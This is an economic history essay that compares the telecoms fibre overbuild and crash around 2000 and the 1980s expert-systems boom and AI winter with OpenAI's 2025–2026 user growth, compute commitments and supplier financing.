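The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to new competitors. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and trace it to changes in technology and regulation together, which made the market's future very hard to forecast. New carriers raised money by selling shares and bonds. By Galbi's figures, new local carriers owned 0.6 million miles of fibre in 1995 and 4.7 million in 1999. (These figures count every strand, so a ten-mile cable with 100 strands is 1,000 fibre miles.)

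Companies seem to have laid most of the new long-distance fibre after Coffman and Odlyzko published their correction. Galbi counts 3.4 million miles in 1997 and only 3.7 million in 1998, but Odlyzko reports in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that the total grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Galbi leaves out some builders, such as electricity companies, so the two series may not match exactly.

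Each carrier wanted its own network, so many of them dug along the same routes. In Washington, D.C., companies laid fibre beside lines that others had put down a month earlier, and Gerena reports that the mayor eventually suspended the digging. A consultant quoted in the Rocky Mountain News' *Fiber-optic fallout* thought the 800 fibres between Denver and Chicago were about right for long-term needs, but complained that probably eight companies had built them when there should have been two. Each company had to pay for its own trench and find its own customers.

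Equipment makers lent the new carriers much of the money to buy their equipment. Suppose an equipment maker lends a carrier $100 million to buy its switches. The maker reports $100 million of sales and its shares rise, although the carrier paid with the maker's own money. If the carrier fails, the maker is left with a bad loan and a claim on used switches when other failed carriers are selling theirs too.

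Lucent, the world's largest telecoms equipment company, committed $5.7 billion in credit to customers in 2000, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. That equalled about 15% of its fiscal 1999 revenue. Its Canadian rival Nortel had commitments of $4.1 billion at the end of 2000, which it cut to $2.8 billion within three months. Cisco, which made internet routers, had offered $1.1 billion.

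The borrowers were often companies that banks and bond investors would not fully fund. Lucent gave a $50 million credit line to Jato, a small broadband company that planned to serve 14 markets. Jato then decided to expand to 50, relying on a share sale to help pay for it. According to eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent*, Jato withdrew the sale after the stock market fell in April 2000 and had run out of cash by the end of the year. Nortel lent $150 million to NETtel, which went bankrupt in October 2000. The highest bid for all its assets was $21.4 million.

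The investor Tunguz estimates that suppliers failed to collect 33% to 80% of their loans. Their losses were smaller than the headline commitments suggest, because customers had not drawn all the credit. Leap Wireless, for instance, had a $1.35 billion line from Lucent but owed only $111 million. Lending was one way Lucent brought sales forward. The American markets regulator, the SEC (2005), also accused Lucent officers and staff of using undisclosed credits and side agreements to persuade customers to buy in fiscal 2000.

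### Why there was so much spare capacity

False forecasts explain only part of the glut. Odlyzko estimates that demand for long-distance capacity grew about fourfold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, far less than the sixteenfold growth that doubling every year would have produced. Most of the network still carried telephone calls and private data lines that companies leased for their own use, and both grew more slowly. The last column below is calculated from Odlyzko's shares and growth rates.

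| Use | Share of bandwidth at end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size at end of 2001 (total in 1997 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | – | 399 |

A company that applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network would therefore have built about four times too much capacity, even if its figure for internet growth was correct.

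Fibre miles grew fivefold over the same four years, which would have been about right for fourfold growth in demand. But engineers had also learned to send many colours of light down the same strand, which raised each strand's capacity about a hundredfold, so potential capacity grew about 500 times. The builders had reason to hurry because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. If it had been, total demand would have grown about 2,500 times, more than even this network could have carried.

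Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* put the share of fibre in use at 5% in June 2001, and Dreazen put it at 2.7% in September 2002. Such low shares overstate the waste, because a company that is already digging a trench can sensibly add spare strands and leave them without equipment until it needs them. In early 2002 some analysts doubted that there was a glut, since most routes between big cities were filling up, according to Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber-optic firms?*, but Odlyzko's figures make that hard to believe. The busiest American internet route, between New York and Washington, had a capacity of about 140 billion bits per second in mid-2002, although a single strand with the best equipment could carry 800 billion.

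### The crash

Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, so a connection that had cost $100 then cost about $12. Carriers that had borrowed expecting bandwidth to be scarce could not repay their lenders at such prices. Odlyzko's *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World* cites a transatlantic cable that cost 360networks $850 million to build and sold for $18 million. The capacity remained after bankruptcy, and carriers that had shed their debts could charge even less than before, which threatened competitors still repaying theirs.

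WorldCom announced in June 2002 that it had wrongly recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as capital investment, which made its profits look larger. It filed for bankruptcy in July. By September the known irregularities exceeded $7.4 billion, and the company's former controller pleaded guilty to criminal fraud that month. Other well-known carriers also filed for bankruptcy, including Global Crossing, XO Communications and McLeod. Tunguz counts 47 failures between 2000 and 2003 among the new local carriers alone.

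Sidak blames WorldCom for much of the overbuilding. He argues that rivals had good reason to trust its traffic figures, since it carried 37% or more of American backbone traffic and nobody else could see the data. He cites a consultancy's finding that these figures led carriers to misallocate a significant part of the $90 billion they had invested in long-distance networks. Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, disagreed, telling Dreazen that blaming WorldCom was like blaming the man with the starting pistol for the deaths of the sprinters. Even without WorldCom's figures, deregulation and cheap capital would probably have produced some overbuilding, and competitors could have noticed that their own traffic was not growing at the rate WorldCom reported.

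Capital spending fell much sooner after the share-price peak than it had in the Railway Mania. In June 2001, 14 months after the stock market began to fall, *Deseret News* reported a sharp decline in investment. Many of the new carriers depended on continued borrowing, and Tunguz writes that billions of dollars were available in January 2001 and nothing by April. Noam (2006) reports that capital investment fell by half, after the industry had accumulated more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide. The consultant Mark Bruneau calculated that American carriers spent at least $70 billion more from 1997 to 2002 than traffic warranted, according to a *Boston Globe* report quoted in Mondaq's *FNUSA publishes report on the $70 billion fiber optic mistake*.

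According to Noam, the industry stabilised in 2004, about four years after the bust began. It had recovered somewhat by 2006, but not to the pace of the bubble years.

### Internet use after the crash

The fall in spending had little visible effect on internet use. The table gives Odlyzko's figures for the United States; the number of broadband lines in 2003 is an estimate.

| Year | Backbone traffic in December (terabytes) | Broadband lines in December (million) | Telecoms revenue ($ billion) |
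|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | – | 231 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | – | 246 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 2.8 | 269 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 7.1 | 293 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 12.8 | 302 |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 19.9 | 294 |
| 2003 | 140,000–250,000 | 27.0 | 300 |

Traffic grew eight- or ninefold in the three years before the end of 2000 and about sevenfold in the three years after. The ranges are too wide to rule out a modest slowdown, but they rule out a collapse like the one in investment. In 2002 Cerf expected growth to fall as low as 40% the following year, but Odlyzko's estimates put it at more than 75%. Growth did eventually slow. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) measured growth of 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024 at internet exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another.

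The broadband figures, which don't depend on estimates of traffic, show much the same pattern. Americans added 5.7 million lines in 2001 and about 7.1 million in each of the next two years. Revenue from telecoms services fell by less than 3% in 2002, even as the carriers' equipment suppliers lost much of their business.

Usage could keep growing because the long-distance network already had far more capacity than people needed. Odlyzko estimated that after the crash, carrying a home user's data across the backbone cost only about $2 a month. The limit on usage was the last stretch of cable to people's homes, where the crash may have done some harm. *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (The Seattle Times, January 2002) described fibre that ended a few yards from the buildings it was supposed to serve because the companies had run out of money to connect them. Some households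 would probably have got fast connections years earlier if investors had spent less on parallel long-distance routes and more on local ones.

The telecoms crash suggests that if companies overbuilt data centres and then stopped building, people could keep using existing AI models on the chips already in place, perhaps at much lower prices. Progress on new models would be less secure, because frontier labs use more compute for each generation, whereas internet traffic needed only a small fraction of the fibre in the ground. A similar fall in AI spending would therefore probably limit the labs sooner than the telecoms crash limited internet users.

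### Lucent, Nortel and Bell Labs

Odlyzko describes the episode as a crash among suppliers but not in services. Lazonick and March report in *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies* that revenue at Lucent, one of those suppliers, fell from $38.3 billion in fiscal 1999 to $8.8 billion in fiscal 2006, and its workforce from 153,000 to 29,800. Part of the decline came from spinning off divisions, but Lucent also came close to bankruptcy between 2001 and 2003. It did not regain its place as an innovative competitor when the industry recovered, and in December 2006 it became a subsidiary of its French rival Alcatel. Nortel emerged from the crash larger than Lucent, though both had lent heavily to customers who could not repay.

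Bell Labs, whose researchers had invented the transistor and much of modern communications technology, depended on its owner, Lucent, which had lost most of its revenue. Noam writes that telecoms research in general "withered". It is hard to say how much this slowed network technology. Carriers could meet several years of growth by switching on idle fibre with equipment designed during the boom, so missing inventions would hardly show up in the traffic figures for 2002 or 2003.

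The telecoms businesses that paid for much of the research lost the most when orders stopped, while the carriers' customers noticed little. AI research is exposed differently, because the frontier labs do much of it themselves. If outside investors gave them less money, OpenAI and Anthropic might have to cut research long before customers used their products less.

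## The expert systems boom of the 1980s and the AI winter

The AI boom of the 1980s was built on expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to problems normally left to specialists. By 1985 companies were investing about $1 billion a year in AI, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). The market for specialised AI computers began to collapse in 1987, and the main American funder of AI research soon cut its support. Periods of scarce money and low interest like this are called AI winters. Research continued, mostly on ordinary computers, which kept improving without money from AI investors.

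### Rules and the machines that ran them

An expert system combines a list of rules, such as one that adds a certain cable to any order with a certain disk drive, with an inference engine, a general program that works out which rules apply to the case at hand. Knowledge engineers interviewed experts, wrote the rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the expert when the system made a mistake. The engine worked for any subject, so companies could sell it without rules, as a "shell" for customers to fill with their own. More computing power could make an expert system faster, but people still had to write all its rules.

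Most AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language that needed more memory than the shared computers of the early 1970s could easily provide. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) describes how Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) responded by designing a computer especially for Lisp. They had a prototype by 1974. In 1980 people from their laboratory founded two companies to sell such machines, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). LMI sold about a dozen in its first year, at $100,000 each.

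### The signs of adoption

The best evidence for expert systems came from XCON, a program that chose the right components for each customer's order at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it, and it went into service in 1981. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON saved DEC $25 million a year and was for several years the only commercial expert system that other companies could use to judge the technology. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, reports that DEC boasted of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system.

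XCON was a favourable case because DEC designed the computers, so its own engineers could say which parts fitted together. A doctor or a banker works with much less certain facts. Outsiders also had trouble checking claims about how much such systems earned. *AI memories*, a personal account of the period, describes a man from United Airlines telling a small conference in 1984 that an in-house pricing system was earning the airline over $100 million a year. The writer assumed the man had misspoken, but others in the audience thought he was serious.

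Large companies, including IBM, General Electric and General Motors, built expert systems for their own use, and many corporations rushed to set up AI groups. One founder remembered a new expert-system company appearing about once a week. But AI groups were an expense, and their number reflected how many managers expected to profit from the technology rather than how many had done so. Sales of Lisp machines were also misleading. Phillips writes that the hype led many companies to buy Symbolics machines without knowing what to do with them. In 1984, the year it went public, Symbolics shipped machines that did not yet work so that it could record the sales, and repaired them afterwards.

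Fear of foreign competition, as well as results, drove government investment. In 1981 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers by 1992. The government reportedly set aside $850 million for it. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and pioneer of expert systems, warned Americans that only massive public investment could stop Japan overtaking them in computing. Britain responded to Japan's project with the £350 million Alvey programme. In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar effort covering faster computers, robotic vehicles and software to assist pilots and naval commanders.

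The initiative roughly tripled DARPA's annual support for AI, from $14 million to $44 million. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) quotes an observer who worried that the programme's AI manager might have "more money than scientists". To build general-purpose tools for expert systems, DARPA chose two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, both of which Feigenbaum had helped to found. Teknowledge had no track record, and IntelliCorp was a struggling genetics software company that had only just moved into AI, but they had submitted the best proposals DARPA received.

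At a 1984 conference panel called "The Dark Ages of AI", Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, within five years, military projects failed, start-ups closed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He noted that some people called this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter scientists feared would follow an atomic war. The boom continued despite the warning. Phillips puts the market for Lisp machines at $85 million in 1985 and $200 million in 1986, though the two estimates may not be strictly comparable.

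### The collapse of the Lisp machine market

According to Phillips, the makers of Lisp machines were running out of new customers by 1987, because the people interested in such machines had already bought them. The accelerator effect therefore began to work against the makers. General-purpose workstations were also becoming good enough to run Lisp. In July 1987 Sun Microsystems introduced a workstation that it said matched one of DEC's large VAX computers at a tenth of the price, according to Dow Jones News Service's *Sun Microsystems Introduces Sun-4 Series Of Workstations* (1987). Symbolics machines were still much better for writing Lisp programs, but they cost about twice as much as Sun's. Sun could also spread its development costs over far more customers, most of whom had no interest in AI.

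LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, three months before Sun's announcement, so cheap workstations were not its only problem. It had raised $40 million from investors but had been unprofitable since 1980 and was losing customers to Symbolics. Texas Instruments, which had bought a quarter of LMI in 1983, had also licensed its design and begun selling a rival machine at lower prices. Texas Instruments' own automation and AI businesses lost money in 1987, partly because a major customer of its contract manufacturing had gone bankrupt. Tech Monitor presumed that this customer was LMI.

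Symbolics, which had 58% of the market in 1986, lost more than $25 million on sales of $104 million in its 1987 financial year. The price of its machines had fallen from $140,000 to $40,000 over six years. In 1986, expecting further growth, the company had signed ten-year leases on offices in Massachusetts and Los Angeles. It no longer needed the space but struggled to find anyone to take it over. The leases were still a burden when Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. They resemble, on a small scale, the purchase commitments of today's AI companies. Xerox and Texas Instruments had left the market before Symbolics went bankrupt.

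The software companies declined more slowly. Customers wanted finished applications, but the vendors mostly sold empty shells, leaving each buyer with the expensive work of writing rules. Expert systems also gave unreliable answers in cases their developers had not foreseen, and could not learn when circumstances changed. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems. Assuming each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, which DEC could justify if the systems really saved it $40 million. A company with similar costs and a tenth of the savings would have lost money.

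Senator adds that many expert systems handled only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's time, for example, so automating it would have saved little. But some of the technology survived inside other products, such as database software that applies rules automatically. None of the four best-known expert-system companies exists today, though all lasted until at least the late 1990s.

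### DARPA's cuts

Strategic Computing received less than planned from the start. The table compares DARPA's original plan with later allocations, using Roland and Shiman's figures.

| Year | Original plan ($ million) | Actual funding ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |
| 1990 | 150 | under 100 |

(The 1986 figure leaves out $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University.)

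The early shortfalls had causes other than disappointment with AI. In 1985 DARPA moved some projects to the missile-defence programme, and in 1986 Congress was trying to reduce the federal deficit. That year AI funding within Strategic Computing fell only $1.7 million short of the planned $21.5 million, while the programme to design new computers lost more than a third of its budget.

DARPA began to target AI for cuts after Jack Schwartz took over its computing office in late 1987. Schwartz, a mathematician, thought that AI was possible in principle but that its existing methods would not work on larger problems. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, where adding rowers would not help. His office's funding for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, while he tried to protect work on parallel computers, which divide a task among many processors.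 One official's judgement could matter this much because most federal money for AI came from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department, according to the National Academies.

Britain had seen something similar in 1973. The mathematician Sir James Lighthill, reviewing AI for the government, reported that AI programs solved toy problems but would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities in real ones. The research council cut funding, and Phillips writes that British AI took ten years to recover. The cuts came because funders had changed their minds about what AI could do, not because a market had crashed. The effect was mostly limited to Britain. Haigh argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s, and membership of the AI group in the main American computing society nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, from 1,241 to 3,500.

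### Did the bust slow AI?

Some research clearly suffered in the late 1980s. Earlier budget cuts had already left Carnegie Mellon with one autonomous vehicle instead of five, and at the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its flagship project to build a self-driving military vehicle. Companies broke up teams of skilled programmers. Haigh describes a two-decade slump in which references to AI in books fell to less than a third of their peak and no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010.

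These signs partly reflect the reputation of the term "artificial intelligence". Researchers who worked on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, often called their field machine learning or pattern recognition, so counting uses of the term misses some of the work that led to today's models. At DARPA, Schwartz reduced spending on expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990, but he gave more to speech recognition and to Carnegie Mellon's self-driving research, and started new programmes in neural modelling and machine learning. DARPA then restored much of its basic AI funding for 1991.

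The boom had probably held neural networks back. According to a later column in Communications of the ACM, the dominant approaches from the 1960s to the 1980s drew nothing from statistics or probability. One of the two leading AI textbooks didn't mention neural networks, and the other dismissed them in two sentences. More money for expert systems would have trained more people in methods that the field later left behind. But there were few neural network researchers, so even modest extra funding might have helped them a good deal.

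According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the cheap computers that ruined the Lisp machine companies also gave these researchers enough power to run networks with many layers. Suppose that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two years. A laboratory whose equipment budget was halved in 1990 could then buy in 1992 what it had expected to buy in 1990. Ten times the budget would have put it less than seven years ahead. Neural networks had their breakthrough in computer vision in 2012, 11 doublings from 1990, when a dollar bought about 2,000 times as much computing power. On this assumption, the bust could have delayed access to computing power by a few years, but most of the wait was for better chips, which other customers were paying for.

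*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that AI researchers depended on this general improvement. It estimates that the number of calculations used to train important machine-learning systems doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, close to the rate at which computers were improving anyway. That is about a 50-fold increase over ten years. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a constant budget would supply a 32-fold increase, and the budget would need to grow by only about 4.5% a year to supply the rest. From 2010 to 2022 training compute doubled about every six months, a pace that would give a millionfold increase in a decade and that better chips alone could not have supplied.

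The early data are too thin to show whether the bust caused a pause. Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 systems from 1952 to 2010, about one every three years, and their range for the doubling time is 17 to 29 months. A slowdown lasting a few years after 1987 could easily go undetected. Expert systems aren't included in the trend because they weren't trained.

The 1980s show that AI can keep advancing after its industry collapses, provided that researchers can still get better computers. They could do so easily then because office workers and engineers paid for the progress in hardware. The whole Lisp machine market was worth $200 million in 1986. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of about $1 trillion in 2026, which is 5,000 times as much before adjusting for inflation. Frontier labs now rely on compute growing much faster than chips improve, so a fall in spending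 could hurt them in a way it could not hurt researchers in 1987.

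## OpenAI: user numbers and computing commitments

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion of revenue, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). When it asked investors to cover the gap, it emphasized the popularity of its chatbot, ChatGPT. A year after its release in November 2022, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. By September 2026, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom paid nothing.

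### Four years of growth

The table shows OpenAI's user numbers and finances. Friar gives the run rates and power capacity up to 2025, and the booked revenue comes from You and Bye and from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The 2026 revenue figure is an estimate explained below. Money raised covers only each year's largest investment, and the 2023 funding figures come from press reports.

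| Year | Weekly users (million) | Booked revenue ($ billion) | Run-rate revenue ($ billion) | Data-centre power (gigawatts) | Money raised ($ billion) | Latest valuation ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 0.03 | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 100 (November) | – | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 29 |
| 2024 | 300 (December) | 3.7 | 6 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 157 |
| 2025 | 800 (October) | 13.1 | over 20 | 1.9 | 40 | 500 |
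| 2026 | 1,200 (September) | about 35 | 50 (November) | – | 122 | 852 (March) |

ChatGPT grew fastest in 2025, from 500 million weekly users at the end of March to 800 million in early October, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*. Growth then slowed. CTV News reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and that OpenAI announced more than a billion active users in August. The company reached 1.2 billion users so soon afterwards that it may have started counting people who use only its other products.

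OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers in March 2026. Its spending on compute is harder to track because it is still a private company. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that this spending triples each year, which would put the 2025 figure at about $17 billion.

### How user growth helped to raise money

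Microsoft backed OpenAI before ChatGPT's release and greatly increased its investment two months after it. By late 2025 it had invested more than $13 billion, according to Verdict. Microsoft was also OpenAI's only compute supplier until OpenAI began signing up others.

Larger deals followed as the audience grew. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in March 2025, the month ChatGPT reached 500 million weekly users. On 6 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the number had passed 800 million. tianpan.co's *OpenAI Dev Day 2025* reports that OpenAI and the chipmaker AMD announced a large chip deal the same morning. AMD's shares rose by almost a quarter that day.

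OpenAI (2026) cited its user numbers when it announced its $122 billion funding round in March 2026. It described itself as the fastest technology platform to reach 10 million and 100 million users, and said it would soon be the fastest to reach a billion. It argued that this audience would bring in business customers, because people who use ChatGPT in daily life would adopt it at work.

Sacra's figures give some support to the idea that a mass audience helps a lab win business customers. Businesses supplied just over 40% of OpenAI's revenue in March and more than half by August. But Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses and has far fewer consumers, overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter, so a mass audience evidently isn't necessary.

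User growth also explains only part of the rise in OpenAI's valuation. The March round valued the company at $730 billion before the new money, 46% more than in October 2025. Over the same period, weekly users rose by about an eighth and run-rate revenue by about a fifth. Most of the increase in valuation must have come from higher expectations of later growth, or from investors' willingness to pay more for the same expectations.

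### Announcements, contracts and working data centres

Between January and November 2025, OpenAI announced a series of computing projects whose combined cost far exceeded its revenue. The first was Stargate, a programme of giant data centres. The table lists the main announcements. A letter of intent or a term sheet sets out what companies hope to agree later, so it is much weaker than a purchase commitment.

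| Partner | Date | What the companies announced | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, Oracle and the investment fund MGX (Stargate) | January 2025 | $500 billion of investment over four years | Stated intention |
| Oracle | July to September 2025 | 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, for more than $300 billion over five years | Contract |
| Nvidia | September 2025 | 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI | Letter of intent |
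| AMD | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts of chips | Contract, delivered in stages |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI | Term sheet |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services | Contract |
| Amazon | November 2025 | $38 billion of cloud services over seven years, with $100 billion added in February 2026 | Contract |

Adding up the rows would count some capacity twice. Oracle's data centres for OpenAI are part of Stargate, for example, and Oracle fills them with chips from companies such as Nvidia.

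OpenAI announced computing capacity much faster than it was built. In three weeks it announced deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for 26 gigawatts of chips. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At the end of 2025 the data centres OpenAI was using had a capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts, about one fourteenth of the amount announced. Epoch AI equates this to about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Even so, OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than any other lab.

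In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company told investors that its compute spending through 2030 would total about $600 billion. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years would be $875 billion over five, so the newer figure looks like a cut of almost a third. But OpenAI may always have planned to spend more in the later years, in which case some of the difference is only timing.

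In OpenAI's March 2026 round, Nvidia invested $30 billion instead of the $100 billion in the letter of intent. Value the Markets' *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion Funding with Major Tech Partnerships* describes an accompanying arrangement for 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity, half the original figure. The letter had not committed either company to the full amount, so reducing the deal did not break a contract.

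Some of OpenAI's own funding was also conditional. Of the $50 billion that Amazon agreed to invest, $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Without that $35 billion, the $122 billion round came to $87 billion.

It is unclear how much OpenAI would owe if its revenue stopped growing. Friar writes that the company commits capital in stages as demand appears, and that its contracts leave it some flexibility over suppliers and hardware. That would make OpenAI safer than the headline totals suggest. But most of the terms are private, and she also writes that the company has to commit to computing capacity years in advance. Anthropic, by contrast, discloses a minimum figure for its cloud commitments in its prospectus.

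### Circular financing

Critics call vendor financing circular when the supplier's investment comes back to it as sales. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI is a good example. The money usually returns to Nvidia through a third company, the owner of the data centre.

The first payment in the table is real. The others show what would follow if OpenAI spent the whole sum on renting compute, 60% of the rent paid for Nvidia chips, and the chips cost Nvidia a quarter of their price to make.

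| Payment | Amount ($ billion) | What the recipient records |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys shares from OpenAI | 30 | New capital, which is not revenue |
| OpenAI rents compute from a cloud company | 30 | Cloud revenue |
| The cloud company buys chips from Nvidia | 18 | Chip sales |
| Nvidia pays its own suppliers | 4.5 | Component and manufacturing sales |

At the end, Nvidia has paid out $34.5 billion and received $18 billion, so it has $16.5 billion less cash. It holds shares that cost $30 billion and reports $18 billion of extra sales. The cloud company reports $30 billion of revenue. Neither the sales nor the revenue required ChatGPT to gain any customers.

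The cloud company buys the chips first, often with borrowed money, and recovers the cost from several years of rent. Nvidia therefore gets paid early, while the cloud company and its lenders depend on OpenAI continuing to pay. Oracle is especially exposed because it has borrowed heavily to build data centres.

This arguably inflates demand, because Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell computing products that OpenAI uses, promised $80 billion of the $122 billion round, almost two thirds. Their investment also helps to set a high price for OpenAI's shares, which makes it easier to raise money from others. If OpenAI's customers then spend less than expected, the suppliers lose sales and their OpenAI shares lose value at the same time.

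Investors seem to see a connection between OpenAI's revenue and its suppliers' prospects. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how a report on 8 October 2026 about OpenAI's revenue pulled down the shares of its direct and indirect suppliers. Oracle fell by 5.5%, Nvidia by 2.9% and CoreWeave by 8%.

Defenders reply that the investments spread the risk of building capacity that customers already want. Nvidia bought shares, so OpenAI doesn't have to repay the $30 billion if business is bad, whereas Lucent mostly lent money to its telecoms customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was still buying too little compute to meet demand, even though the hyperscalers were expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year. In such a shortage, Nvidia could probably have sold the same chips to another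 company, so its investment would affect who gets the chips but have little effect on how many it sells.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI demand is mostly circular, because the $80 billion from Amazon and Nvidia is about 11% of one year's hyperscaler spending, and some of it was conditional. It is a weaker answer to worries about whether demand will last, because the shortage partly reflects orders from labs that suppliers and other investors finance. If investors stopped funding the labs, some of the demand for chips would disappear.

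The risk to suppliers would also grow if they guaranteed OpenAI's debts. Quartz (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was discussing a backstop of up to $250 billion with Nvidia to help fund a data centre in Ohio. A backstop is a promise to pay if the customer cannot. At the full $250 billion, it would be more than eight times Nvidia's investment and much closer to the loans that ruined telecoms suppliers.

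AMD's deal works in the opposite direction, giving OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. The right takes effect in stages as OpenAI deploys AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. AMD's shareholders are in effect giving OpenAI a discount, which is worth most if the deal makes AMD more valuable. At $600 a share, the highest target, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

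### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI has tended to underestimate its revenue for the coming year. Stan reports that its 2025 revenue beat its target. For 2026, Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI budgeted for revenue to grow about 2.2-fold, which would mean about $29 billion. Sacra puts revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports growth of 50% in the third quarter, which implies about $10 billion. If the fourth quarter matches the November run rate, it will add about $12.5 billion, bringing the year's total to about $35 billion, a fifth more than the budget.

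Outsiders using run rates have made worse forecasts. In April 2026 Semafor reported that OpenAI's run rate of about $25 billion, up from $21 billion at the end of 2025, implied growth of only 19% in 2026. That calculation assumed no further growth that year, but the run rate doubled within about six months.

The best-known revision, in October 2026, was mostly a change of definition. The *Financial Times* reported on 8 October that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. Press reports in August had put the figure at $68 billion, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) says the company had indicated $70 billion for September. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had cut its 2026 revenue forecast by $20 billion. In the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, for instance, Rozhdestvenskaya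 (2026) compared the $50 billion with earlier forecasts of annual revenue, though she added that, according to Bloomberg, the company still expected to reach $70 billion.

Both numbers were run rates. Wheatley's source explained that the $68 billion included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's figures, while the $50 billion was net. OpenAI took in only $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, so it could not have booked $50 billion for the year, let alone $70 billion.

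The lower number also fits the company's other figures. OpenAI said its run rate had grown by 77% during the third quarter, so $50 billion at the end implies about $28 billion at the start. That is close to its second-quarter revenue multiplied by four, which is about $27 billion. There is no sign that $20 billion of sales had disappeared. But OpenAI had let investors compare figures that measured different things, which gave them good reason to trust its numbers less. The Nasdaq share index fell by 1.25% that day, although Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI's $20bn?* (2026) reported that technology share futures recovered the next morning.

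Landymore, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's sales run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. That implies a target of a little over $60 billion. According to the report, sales fell short because customers had not increased their spending and GPT-6.2, the company's newest model, was poorly received. Two flat months after a quarter of 77% growth are too few to establish a lasting slowdown, but they matter more than usual for a company whose bills keep rising. If OpenAI's compute spending tripled again in 2027, it would reach about $150 billion, three times the November run rate.

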